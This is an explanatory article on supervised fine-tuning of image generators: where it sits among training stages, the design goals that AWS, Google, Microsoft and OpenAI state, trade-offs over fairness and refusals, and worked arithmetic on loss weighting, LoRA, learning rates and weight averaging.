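# Supervised fine-tuning of image generation models toward a developer's design goals

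## What is supervised fine-tuning of an image generator?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of an image generator is further training of a model that can already turn text into pictures. The developer chooses a comparatively small set of images that show the kind of output wanted, pairs each with a text description, and trains the model on them so that its own pictures become more like them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, used SFT on Nova Canvas, an image generator launched in December 2024 with an end-of-life date of 30 September 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Canvas* model page. The product's service card, AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), states that the purpose of SFT is to "increase the alignment between Nova models and our design goals". A design goal is a property that the developer wants the outputs to have. In one of the card's examples, a user who asks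 for a kitchen should get a refrigerator and a microwave, and not a couch or a tiger, although the prompt mentions none of them.

### How the model makes a picture

A text-to-image model begins as a neural network with random weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. In pre-training, the developer sets these weights by running a very large collection of captioned images, much of it from the web, through the network. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the original captions as mostly short, noisy text written for web pages and search engines. It notes that developers now use a second model to write a fuller caption for each image.

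Most current systems are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn by repairing damage. An autoencoder (a network that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and can expand it again) first shrinks the training image. The training program then mixes in random noise. In the flow version, which *Z-Image* (2025) sets out for a model with about six billion weights, the mixture is a weighted average:

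mixture = t × image + (1 − t) × noise

The mixture of noise and image is all noise at t = 0 and all image at t = 1. At t = 0.3, a picture of a kitchen is mostly hidden by noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and predicts the direction from the noise to the image. An older-style diffusion model predicts the noise itself. In both cases, training adjusts the weights to reduce the denoising loss, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value.

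To draw something new, the program starts from pure noise and gives the network the prompt "a kitchen". The network predicts a direction, the program moves the noise a short way along it, and these two steps repeat. Early rounds set the layout, such as where the counter and the window go, and later ones fill in the grain of the wood. A decoder then expands the result to full size. Different starting noise gives a different kitchen. Z-Image's fine-tuned model needs about 100 passes through the network for a good picture. Because this is slow, its developers trained a faster copy that needs eight.

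Many systems also use classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. The network therefore also has to learn to generate images without a prompt. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of 0.1 for omitting the prompt during training.

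Some models instead build an image from tokens, which are coded pieces that the network predicts one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Developers also fine-tune these models. *NextStep-1* (2025), for example, describes one that went through SFT after pre-training.

### Why pre-training gives mixed quality

The denoising loss measures only how well the network recovers the image under the noise, not whether anyone would want to look at that image. A noisy image could have come from many different kitchen pictures, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average over all of them, weighted by how often each kind appears in the data. When a well-trained model makes this prediction at every denoising step, its outputs reproduce the spread of images in its training set. If a third of the kitchen pictures in that set are dim phone snapshots, about a third of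 the kitchens it draws should be too, and the rest will be a mix of estate agents' wide-angle shots, catalogue photographs and computer renderings.

Z-Image's team describes the pre-trained model as having high variance that reflects noisy web data, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) similarly says the model inherits the variance of its training data. According to AWS, a diffusion model can also get noses, fingers and toes wrong even though its training photographs showed them correctly, because it does not explicitly represent the parts of an object.

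Developers also curate pre-training data. The Qwen Team passes its first-stage images through eight filters, which remove corrupted files, duplicates, sexual or otherwise inappropriate content, and images that do not match their captions, among other things. It adds filters for image quality and looks only at the fourth of six data stages, when the resolution rises. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the ERNIE Team at Baidu, describes scoring every pre-training image for attractiveness and showing the higher-scoring ones to the model more often. So one company's "base model" (the pre-trained generator before fine-tuning) may already reflect much of the curation that another company leaves until later.

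Pre-training on beautiful pictures alone is not enough because there are too few of them and they cover too little of the world. A model also needs ordinary snapshots to learn what something like a dish rack looks like. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Emu* that a strong pre-trained model can already draw highly attractive images and only lacks something to steer it toward them every time. On this view, SFT selects among the kinds of images a model can already draw more than it teaches the model new ones. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why adding words such as "professional interior photograph" to a prompt for a kitchen can help.

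### Where SFT comes in the training sequence

"Supervised" means that each input comes with a finished target. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026), another survey, makes the same distinction between SFT, which trains the model to imitate demonstrated outputs, and reward-based training, which scores alternative outputs sampled from the model.

Wu and colleagues compared ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 and found the same order of training stages in all of them. Pre-training comes first, typically on billions of images. Continued training follows on a cleaner set, typically of millions of images, at the resolution the product will use. Next comes SFT, and then preference training, which learns from comparisons or scores of outputs. Eight of the ten reports name continued training as a stage, and the other two include the same work in late pre-training. The Qwen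 Team's figures for Qwen-Image-2.0 show the rough proportions.

| | Pre-training | Continued training | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | about 10,000 |
| Image resolution (pixels) | 256 and 512 | 512 to 2,048 | 512 to 2,048 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

SFT takes up about one per cent of the training steps. The learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, is a tenth of its starting value. The team says it lowered the rate to bring out fine detail while preserving what the model knows about the world. One per cent is still a lot of training, because each step uses a batch of roughly 4,000 to 16,000 images. At that size, 10,000 steps process at least 40 million images, counting repeats.

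Teams differ more in what they use SFT for than in where they put it in the order of training stages. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers aimed for better-looking pictures. JoyAI-Image's developers used thousands of closely annotated samples to improve two particular skills, drawing legible text and showing a scene from several viewpoints. NextStep-1's fine-tuning set had five million samples, some for image editing. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a switch from generic captions to text written like users' instructions, which the model's developers report improved both prompt following and the look of the images.

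The label can also mislead. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), "supervised fine-tuning" covers the model's first training on images paired with captions, because all earlier training used images alone. Most other teams would count much of that as pre-training. The term doesn't specify how much data was used or for what purpose, so anyone comparing two developers' claims about SFT has to look at what the stage involved.

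### Weights, prompts and filters

Parts of a product other than SFT can also change the kitchen in the picture a user receives, and people often confuse them with SFT.

Customers can also fine-tune an image generator. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), the card for an earlier Amazon model, describes customers training the base model on their own image-caption pairs to produce a version that only they can use. The aim may be to keep one subject, such as a pet, a shoe or a handbag, the same from picture to picture. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas now supports fine-tuning* (2025) announced the same option for Nova Canvas that April, for brands that wanted images in their own style. This is also supervised training that changes the model's weights, but it serves the customer's goal and is meant to have a narrower effect. A cabinet maker who fine-tunes on photographs of its own units wants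 the prompt "a kitchen" to produce kitchens with those units, while a developer uses SFT to improve pictures of kitchens, beaches, dogs and other subjects for every user. Dai and colleagues likewise distinguish their work from personalisation because it aims at general attractiveness across a wide range of subjects. Instead of fine-tuning, Titan users could also supply up to five example images with a request, which are part of the input and don't change the weights.

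Rewriting the prompt does not change the generator's weights. Qwen-Image-2.0 comes with a Prompt Enhancer, a separate language model that turns a short request into a detailed one. It might expand "a kitchen" into a paragraph about a farmhouse kitchen with oak cupboards and low morning light, which the generator then draws. ERNIE-Image has a similar component. The Prompt Enhancer had its own SFT stage, on pairs of short and long prompts, so "SFT" in the Qwen-Image-2.0 report can refer to training either the rewriter or the generator. Prompt rewriting also makes the effect of fine-tuning harder to measure. If the base model gets the original prompt and the fine-tuned model gets the expanded one, some of the improvement comes from the rewriter.

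Nova Canvas checked each prompt before generating an image and refused the request if the prompt triggered a filter. It then ran further filters on the generated image and delivered it only if it passed. The prompt "A kitchen" would normally pass, but filters can only block an image. They cannot add a missing refrigerator or straighten a warped cupboard door. AWS lists the tuning of these filters as a separate step from SFT, aimed at the same design goals. Customers could not turn the filters off, so an outsider who found the service well behaved could not tell how much of that came from the model's weights and how much from the filters.

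The Qwen Team sorts its model's failures along similar lines. If the model has seen too little of something, such as kitchens with clay ovens, the team's system gathers more training images of it. If the model could draw the picture but misread the request, the system adjusts the rewriter. For alignment failures, it changes the scoring used in reinforcement learning, a form of preference training. The system doesn't assign any type of failure to SFT. The report gives no reason, but it may be because the team applies SFT once in each round of training as a general polish, not to repair particular faults.

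### How the practice arose

Language model developers were already fine-tuning on small, carefully written sets of examples when image researchers took up the idea. In 2023, Dai and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a large image model on about 2,000 hand-picked pictures. As far as they knew, they were the first to focus on fine-tuning a model to make better-looking images in general, rather than to teach it a new subject, style or editing skill.

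By the second half of 2025, supervised fine-tuning had become routine enough for a short description. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives it one paragraph, which says that people annotate images in an organised set of categories and that the chosen images must be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. The brightness requirement presumably made dimly lit scenes less likely to be chosen. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes 10,000 steps on images from top-quality sources. A model screened these images for visible defects and mismatched captions before people checked them.

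Wu and colleagues conclude that a laboratory entering the field in 2026 no longer needs to discover a training recipe and only has to carry out the shared one well. However, their ten reports come from developers who publish their methods. Wu and colleagues also note that the companies behind some of the strongest generators, including Google with Nano Banana and OpenAI with GPT-Image-2, disclose almost nothing about how they build them. Outsiders can only infer whether these companies follow this sequence.

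## What design goals do developers state?

AWS announced service cards for Titan Image Generator and Nova Canvas in December 2024. AWS describes such cards as a single place for customers to read about a product's intended uses, limitations and design choices. The Titan card covers the version current on 3 December 2024, and an updated Nova Canvas card covers the version current on 2 July 2025. Both contain the sentence about SFT and "our design goals", with only the product name changed. Neither card lists those goals, so a reader has to collect them from the rest of the document.

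In the Nova Canvas card, AWS writes that it filters prompts to comply with "safety, fairness and other design goals". A glossary at the end has eight headings, including safety, fairness, veracity and governance. Some of these, such as governance, describe how a company conducts itself and can't be taught to a model through training images. More concrete goals appear throughout the text. AWS trained both Nova Canvas and Titan to favour "typical" objects, such as hands with five fingers, unless the prompt asks for something else. It wants the models to create new images rather than imitate existing works. It also designed Titan to produce photorealistic styles, an aim that the Nova Canvas card doesn't repeat.

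### The control levers

AWS uses "behavior" to mean a model's tendency to make the same kind of image from the same kind of prompt and settings. The control levers are the things that can change this behavior.

| Control lever | Titan Image Generator | Nova Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Listed separately, as "unlabeled" | Part of one entry, "training data corpus" |
| Fine-tuning data | Listed separately, as "labeled" | Not mentioned separately |
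| A reference image that guides the composition | Listed | Listed |
| Settings, such as the seed (which fixes the starting noise) and negative prompts (things to keep out) | Listed | Listed |
| Filters on prompts and finished images | Listed | Listed |

Customers control the reference image and the settings, while AWS controls the original training data and the filters. The Titan list presents the labelled fine-tuning data as something AWS can change without changing the pre-training data. The Nova Canvas list doesn't make that distinction, but the same card still includes supervised fine-tuning among its development steps, so AWS had not dropped the practice. The shorter wording may just be an editorial change.

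AWS describes Titan's pre-training data as "unlabeled", which is puzzling because it explains elsewhere in the card that the model learns from images and their captions. The pre-training images must therefore have come with text. The labels in the fine-tuning set were presumably something more, perhaps better captions or quality judgements, but AWS doesn't specify.

### Amazon's test of an effective image

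Both cards contain a test of success. A skilled human evaluator looks at the prompt, any reference images and the result, and calls the image "effective" if it meets four conditions:

1. It has the content that the prompt requested.
2. It makes reasonable assumptions about what the prompt left unsaid.
3. It is free from defects and errors of composition.
4. It is consistent with the standards of safety, fairness and other properties that the evaluator values.

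An image that fails any of the four is ineffective. A model's overall effectiveness for a particular use is the percentage of prompts that give an effective result.

If the prompt is "a living room with a green sofa", two evaluators will rarely disagree about whether the picture has a green sofa, because they can check it against the prompt. To judge an assumption about something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a bed, they need a view of what is normal, and that differs between countries and households. AWS gives a bed in a living room as an example of a mistaken assumption, but someone who lives in a studio flat might think it reasonable.

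Evaluators can agree more easily on defects, although the prompt doesn't define those either. Prompts for a table rarely specify the number of legs, so the evaluator relies on knowing what tables look like. Evaluators should agree almost completely about defects in a catalogue photograph, and much less about defects in a surrealist painting. AWS notes that unrealistic objects can be an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the use.

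Safety and fairness depend most on who is judging. The card refers to the evaluator's standards, not Amazon's. A schoolbook publisher and a horror-film poster designer could both apply the test correctly to the same bloody image and reach opposite conclusions.

This makes the test a poor way to find out whether SFT worked. AWS fine-tunes toward its own goals, but evaluators judge by whatever they value. Letting them do so makes sense in a document for customers, and AWS tells customers to define and measure effectiveness for themselves. AWS also ranks possible errors by their harm to the people involved, which a pass-or-fail verdict on each image doesn't reflect. The ranking changes with the job. In the Titan card's example, a designer is planning someone's home, and harmful or inappropriate content is the worst error. In the Nova Canvas card's example, a brand is making an advertisement,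 and misrepresenting the product is the worst error, while harmful content comes third.

The four conditions also leave out visual appeal, which was the main purpose of SFT for Dai and colleagues at Meta and for the Qwen Team. A correct but dull picture meets them unless the evaluator counts attractiveness among the "other properties".

### Goals at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) gives the "alignment objective" as reducing violent, gory, sexual and otherwise harmful or inappropriate images, "even when requested by a user". This is a much narrower use of "alignment" than Amazon's, which covers every design goal. Under other headings, Microsoft says it wants legible text, natural-looking portraits, edits that leave the rest of a picture unchanged, and enough variety that the results don't look as if they came from a template.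 To compare the model with its rivals, Microsoft asked people to choose between outputs based on how well they matched the intent of the prompt and how appealing they looked. Microsoft reports that it applied safety measures to the training data and added more at deployment, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for the image generator also called Nano Banana 2, lists supervised fine-tuning among its measures against risk, alongside dataset filtering, reinforcement learning and safety filters. The card gives no details of the examples used. They may not have been images, since the model generates text as well as pictures. Google's list of content to prevent includes medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, which suggests that the company wrote the policy with text at least partly in mind.

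The quality goals in Google's card include precise control over edits, clear lettering in posters and diagrams, and factual accuracy in infographics. Google also checked that the new model was not noticeably worse than two earlier ones at popular tasks, so keeping existing abilities was also a goal. According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Google, görsel üretimde yeni bir çerçeve sunan "Nano Banana 2.1" modelini duyurdu* (2026), Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, again emphasizing readable text and keeping characters and products the same from image to image.

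OpenAI's stated aims have shifted in emphasis. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted images that were "not only beautiful, but also useful". Its later *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes the aim as "useful, creative, and safe". The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explains "useful" in practical terms as more consistent results when a user edits an image, more accurate infographics, and more user control. Images 2.6 continues in this direction, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* describes an effort to keep characters and brand details stable over several rounds of editing.

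OpenAI writes in the 2.5 card that its training data includes material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated, and that it filters the data for quality and safety. Some of that material could have been used for SFT, but the card doesn't mention fine-tuning. Most of the card describes the separate checks that block prompts and finished images.

### Sorting the goals

The stated goals fall into three groups, according to what an evaluator would have to look at.

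| Developer | A single image | Many images together | What must not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Requested content, reasonable assumptions, no defects | Diverse results when the prompt leaves people's attributes open | Harmful content, deceptive images of public figures |
| Google DeepMind | Precise edits, clear lettering, factual accuracy | Variety of style | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit or dangerous content |
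| Microsoft | Match to the prompt, visual appeal, legible text | Variety of style and composition | Violent, gory or sexual images |
| OpenAI | Consistent edits, accurate infographics | None in its system card | Sexual, hateful, extremist and violent images, among others |

Google DeepMind also reports on its product page that it evaluates "representation", meaning which kinds of people appear in the images, but gives no target there. Consistency between edits is a borderline case because it involves more than one picture, but an evaluator can check each edited picture against the one before it.

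How a developer puts a goal into fine-tuning data depends on the goal. A photograph of a well-formed hand shows the desired result, so the model can learn from it directly. Variety is a property of the whole set, so the developer has to choose the proportions of different images in it. Exclusions are harder still, because an example can only show what is present. The developer can leave unwanted images out, pair a risky prompt with a harmless picture, or use a filter instead of changing the model's weights.

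AWS changed its stated fairness goal between Titan and Nova Canvas. For Titan, it aimed "to support all human diversity" and tested whether the model could draw people with many combinations of age, gender and skin colour when a prompt asked for them. For Nova Canvas, it aimed "to combat societal bias and cultural appropriation" and tested how often the system blocked biased images. A service could do well on the Nova Canvas test and still be bad at drawing an elderly woman with dark skin. The fairness figures on the two models' cards therefore reflect different goals.

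### "Basketball players"

AWS divides fairness into two design questions: whether the service can draw any variation of a person or object that a user asks for, and what it should draw when the user doesn't specify. The prompt "a women's wheelchair basketball team" falls under the first, and an evaluator can check the picture against the words. AWS illustrates the second with the prompt "basketball players." It notes that some users would want a team whose members resemble one another, while others would want a mix that matches a distribution they have in mind.

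There are several candidates for that distribution. The model could draw men and women equally often, or match their shares among professional players or among everyone who plays the game, including children. It could also match the population of the user's country or of the world. There are reasons for each option. For example, equal numbers avoid suggesting that the sport belongs to men, and the professional shares match what most people see on television. Better data would not settle the choice, because people disagree about which population the pictures should represent, or whether they should represent one at all.

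Even an agreed proportion would not settle how women and men should be grouped within each image. If everyone wanted half the players in 100 images of five-player teams to be women, the model could draw 50 women's teams and 50 men's teams, or 50 teams with three women and 50 with two. Both sets have 250 women among 500 players, but every picture in the first looks like a league team, and every picture in the second looks like a mixed game in a park. A user who asks for one picture sees only one of these teams.

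AWS responds by designing both models to return diverse results "without specifying a desired distribution". This goal rules out a model that draws only men, but an evaluator can't use it to decide whether an 80–20 split is worse than an even one. AWS's reporting is less neutral than this wording, since it gives the gap between female and male faces in pictures of 14 occupations, and a smaller gap is a better result only if equal numbers are the target.

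The test of an effective image can't measure fairness across a set of images, because the evaluator judges one image at a time. Few people would call a single picture of five men playing basketball unfair. It has the requested content and may have no defects, so a model that drew five men every time could score 100 per cent.

AWS advises customers to specify the attributes they want in the prompt. This works for customers who think to do it, but everyone else gets the model's default. Defaulting to diversity can also conflict with accuracy. AWS warns that its models lack information about real distributions, such as the demographics of the French Foreign Legion in the 1960s. Google had a similar problem in 2024, when Gemini drew historical soldiers with an implausible mix of ethnicities.

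### Whose goals?

The phrase "our design goals" refers to the developer's goals. These overlap with what users want, because a company that sells images of kitchens has a commercial reason to make them good. They may also overlap with the interests of people who never use the product but see its pictures or appear in them. AWS writes that its safety goal covers risks to its customers and "to society more broadly". But AWS decides what those risks are, and a model could meet all of the company's goals and still serve users or the public badly.

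Both Amazon cards include a prompt over which these interests conflict, "the president at a KKK rally" (the Ku Klux Klan is an American white supremacist organisation). AWS designed the system to respond with an error message. A political cartoonist might enter this prompt to accuse a president of courting racists, while a forger might enter it to make a fake news photograph. The public has an interest in not being deceived, which AWS gives as its reason for restricting pictures of public figures, but it also has an interest in political satire. Refusing the prompt protects the public from the forger but also denies the cartoonist the picture. OpenAI faces a similar choice, and lists religious satire among the categories that its safeguards should cover.

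Some refusals don't reflect a conflict of this kind, because neither the developer nor the user wants them. Customers told AWS that the first version of Titan sometimes blocked harmless prompts, and AWS added training data for the second version to reduce the problem. But AWS intends the system to refuse prompts like the cartoonist's, so more accurate filtering would not get the cartoonist a picture.

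Progress toward one goal can also make another harder to meet. Users generally want realistic images, and OpenAI reports in its system card for Images 2.5 that the model's images are more realistic than its predecessor's. OpenAI also warns there that, without safeguards, this realism would make deepfakes (fabricated pictures of real people or events) more convincing.

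## How does a labelled image change the model's weights?

SFT normally uses the same denoising loss as pre-training. The developer changes the images and captions, along with a few settings that control how far the weights move. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a "picture" of a single number.

### One training step

In Z-Image's formula, t rises from noise to image. Many papers count the other way, so from here on t = 0 means a clean image and t = 1 means pure noise. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, use this direction. In this notation, a training step looks like this:

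1. The program takes a compressed training image, x0, and draws random noise, e, and a noise level, t.
2. It mixes them: x_t = (1 − t) × x0 + t × e.
3. Given x_t, t and the caption, the network predicts the velocity, e − x0, which is the direction from the image to the noise.
4. The program squares the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

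Suppose x0 = 2, e = −1 and t = 0.5. The network's input is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and the target velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network predicts −2, it is off by 1, so the squared error is 1. Subtracting t times the velocity from the input recovers the image, so a prediction of −2 implies a clean image of 0.5 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5, while the correct velocity gives 2.

Suppose a network has one weight, −4, which it multiplies by an input of 0.5 to predict −2, when the target is −3. The squared error is 1. Increasing the weight slightly would increase the error by about the same amount, so the training program lowers the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight becomes −4.01, the prediction becomes −2.005, and the error falls to about 0.99. A real training step adjusts billions of weights at once, using the error averaged over a batch of images.

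For an older-style diffusion model, the loss is the squared error in predicting the noise e. A conversion formula in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) turns the velocity of −2 into a noise prediction of −0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. For a model that builds images from tokens, the loss is the negative log of the probability it gave the correct next token.

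The caption affects the result because it is part of the input. For the same mixture of 0.5, the best answer can differ between "a kitchen" and "a beach". The component that encodes the caption often stays fixed. Lee, Liu and colleagues kept it fixed when they fine-tuned an early version of Stable Diffusion in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023).

### Why the outputs shift

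Now suppose that every picture in the pre-training set has one of two values. Seventy per cent sit at −1, which stands for dull, and 30 per cent at +1, which stands for vivid. At full noise (t = 1), the mixture has no trace of the picture left in it. If the network's guess for x0 is g, its average squared error is

0.7 × (g + 1)² + 0.3 × (g − 1)² = g² + 0.8g + 1

which is lowest at g = −0.4. This is the mean of the data, and Esser and colleagues point out that the same holds for any data set at full noise.

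The guess of −0.4 is a compromise that sets the direction of the first denoising step, though no picture in this world has that value. As the noise clears, the guess moves toward one of the real values. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, then at t = 0.5 the best guess is about +0.5 for a mixture of 0.5 and about −0.9 for a mixture of −0.5. By the last step, about 30 per cent of the starting noises have become a vivid picture and the rest a dull one.

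The developer then fine-tunes on vivid pictures only until the loss stops falling. The average error is now (g − 1)², which is lowest at g = +1. This value is best for every mixture and noise level, so every starting noise leads to a vivid picture.

The same change improves the model's pictures and makes them less diverse, because the model drew two kinds of picture before fine-tuning and draws only one afterwards. A real fine-tuning set has thousands of different vivid pictures, so the outputs don't collapse to a single image. But the network learns whatever those pictures have in common, including features the developer didn't mean to select. If the most attractive kitchen photographs mostly show large, sunlit rooms with nobody in them, the model will draw fewer cramped kitchens with someone at the stove.

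Developers try to counter this by balancing the set. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using hand-filtered images to stop the model from producing low-quality outputs, and resampling to keep the categories balanced. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (August 2026) warns that professional image sources cover a narrower range of subjects and styles than the web does. Swift-Image's developers therefore rebalance the categories when they raise the quality. Rebalancing can protect only those attributes for which someone has made a category.

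In the toy world, the model could draw vivid pictures before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning only made them more likely. This matches Dai and colleagues' hypothesis about Emu, and Swift-Image's developers take the same view of SFT. But the loss doesn't limit fine-tuning to pictures the model can already draw. If the fine-tuning pictures had the value +3, which the model had never seen, its best guess would move to +3. So the hypothesis is about what happens in practice, when the data set is small and the training is short.

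### Four uses for a label

A label can enter training as the caption. If a developer fine-tunes on vivid pictures captioned "a kitchen", the prompt "a kitchen" will produce vivid pictures. If the captions all say "a vivid kitchen" instead, the model learns what to draw for "a vivid kitchen", and its output for "a kitchen" changes only to the extent that the network treats the two prompts alike. So leaving a quality out of the captions makes it the default, while naming it gives users some control over it. Swift-Image's developers suggest that a model can also learn the flaws in pre-training images as concepts, and avoid them, if the captions describe those flaws accurately.

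A label can also be used to choose which images to train on. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) scored about 300 million images for qualities such as attractiveness and complexity, and kept the top 3,350. The network they fine-tuned never received the scores, so the selected images all counted equally in the loss, and the rejected images had no effect.

A style tag is an extra condition that the network receives alongside the caption. In the toy world, the developer could keep all the pictures and tag each one "dull" or "vivid". The best guess at full noise would then be −1 with one tag and +1 with the other. The model could still produce both kinds of picture, and whoever runs it would choose between them. But someone has to set the tag for each new picture, and part of the training goes into dull pictures that few people will request.

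Finally, a label can be a weight on the loss, so that some images count for more than others. Lee and colleagues had people mark generated images as good or bad matches to their prompts, and trained a reward model to predict those judgements as a score, r. They then fine-tuned the generator with this loss:

loss = average over generated images of [r × −log p(image | prompt)] + β × average over pre-training images of [−log p(image | prompt)]

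Here p(image | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to an image for that prompt. A diffusion model can't easily compute this probability exactly, but a weighted form of the denoising loss gives an upper limit on −log p. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between the two as relatively small. Developers can therefore multiply each image's denoising loss by its score.

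### Selection as a weight of 0 or 1

The first term of Lee and colleagues' formula includes ordinary data selection as a special case. If r is 1 for the images a developer keeps and 0 for the others, the rejected images add nothing to the loss. What remains is, up to a constant factor, the plain loss on the chosen images. In the toy world, with different weights for dull and vivid pictures, the best guess at full noise is

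g = (0.3 × vivid weight − 0.7 × dull weight) / (0.3 × vivid weight + 0.7 × dull weight)

| Dull weight | Vivid weight | Best guess at full noise | Vivid share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.26 | 63% |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 100% |

*Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) proves more generally that training on data whose proportions a reward has shifted is equivalent to training on the original data with suitable weights on the denoising loss. Showing an image more often has the same effect on average as giving it a larger weight, so the middle row could also describe a developer who shows each vivid picture four times as often as each dull one.

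Graded weights use the labels better than a cutoff does and preserve more diversity, but they leave more dull pictures in the outputs. Developers can combine the two methods. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes generating 100 images for each prompt, keeping the ten with the highest scores, and weighting those ten by score.

The second term of the formula pulls the model back toward its pre-training data. Lee and colleagues added it because generated images vary little, so a model trained on them alone can overfit, learning the peculiarities of those images. They observed that the pictures looked more natural with this term. In the toy world, fine-tuning on vivid pictures with the term at full strength (β = 1) gives a best guess of +0.3, between the old value and the new one.

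Another model can also supply a training target. For a version of Swift-Image with three billion weights, the developers added a loss term for the difference between its velocity prediction and that of the full-sized model on the same noisy input. The small model then learns from both the training image and the full-sized model's prediction.

### Changing all the weights or adding a few

In full fine-tuning, the optimiser can change every weight in the generator. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A network stores its weights in large tables called matrices. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives the update to a matrix W with m rows and n columns as the product of two thin matrices:

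change in W = A × B

A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and r (the rank) is much smaller than m or n. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, full fine-tuning changes nine million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 96,000, about one per cent as many. LoRA relies on the change that fine-tuning needs being simple enough to fit into a few directions.

*Fanar 2.0* (2026), a set of Arabic AI models, used a parameter-efficient method of this general kind for its image generator to save computation and avoid overfitting on curated data. Startsev and colleagues updated all the weights, as did *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025).

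It is not clear that LoRA preserves more of the base model's abilities than full fine-tuning does. The survey of LoRA variants cites experiments in which LoRA models stayed closer to their pre-trained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fitted the new data more closely. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that this pattern depends on testing each method at only one learning rate. In its experiments on language models, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also learned less and forgot less. When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training, some version of the fully fine-tuned model always learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

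*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods in eight settings with language models and four in which an image model learned to draw a particular cat. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of the 12. That is a reason to choose LoRA over similar methods, but it doesn't show that LoRA beats full fine-tuning. Learning to draw one cat is also a much narrower task than improving a model's pictures in general.

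### Learning rate

The learning rate has the most direct effect on how far the weights move. Most of these teams use the AdamW optimiser, which usually keeps each weight's step no larger than about the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps can move a weight by roughly 0.1 if every step goes in the same direction. Most weights move much less, because different images pull them in different directions.

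Swift-Image's developers used this rate for 10,000 steps of about 4,000 images each. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports the same peak rate for 20,000 steps of 128 images. Counting repeats, Swift-Image therefore processed about 40 million images during SFT, and LongCat-Image about 2.6 million. *Wan-Image* (2026) reports a rate three times as high for 13,000 steps. The learning rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a developer fine-tuned a model.

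The settings also affect comparisons between data sets. To isolate the effect of the data, Fanar's team trained a separate model on each data set with the same settings, but those settings may suit one data set better than another. Startsev and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, averaging and number of steps for each combination of model and data set. This is fairer to each data set, but any difference in results then reflects both the data and the settings.

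### Averaging the weights

Developers often release an average of several sets of weights instead of the last set. Wan-Image's developers kept a running average during SFT with a ratio of 0.9998:

new average = 0.9998 × old average + 0.0002 × current weights

This average mostly reflects the last 5,000 steps or so. *LLaDA-Image* explains why such averaging helps. Even when a developer fixes the overall mix of data, each batch differs a little and so changes the weights slightly differently. Late in training, benchmark scores rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that are about equally good, so the highest score is partly due to luck. LLaDA-Image's developers instead merged several checkpoints, which gave steadier results across benchmarks.

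Developers can also average the weights of models from separate training runs. *Model soups* (2022) introduced this for networks that classify images and text, as an alternative to keeping only the best of several fine-tuned models. The averaged model takes no longer to run than a single model. *Diffusion Soup* (2024) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its average of models fine-tuned on separate parts of the data scored higher than one model trained on all of it, on automatic measures of prompt following and predicted human preference.

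Kandinsky's developers first fine-tuned the model on 153,000 realistic images that people had chosen for composition, lighting and other qualities. Its pictures still didn't look photographic, and it became worse at following prompts and drawing text. The developers then divided the images into nine themes, such as people and nature, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, and took a weighted average of the nine copies' parameters. LongCat-Image's developers similarly merged models that specialised in lighting, portraits or artistic style.

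Averaging works because all the copies start from the same base model and stay close to it. The average keeps changes that the copies share, while accidental ones tend to cancel out. However, a useful change that appears in only one of nine copies shrinks to a ninth of its size in an equal average.

### When to stop

In the toy world, the developer trained until the loss stopped falling, and every output became vivid. Stopping earlier leaves the model between −0.4 and +1, with some of its old diversity. Stopping earlier also limits memorisation. With a few thousand images, the loss can keep falling because the network is learning those particular pictures, which doesn't help with new prompts.

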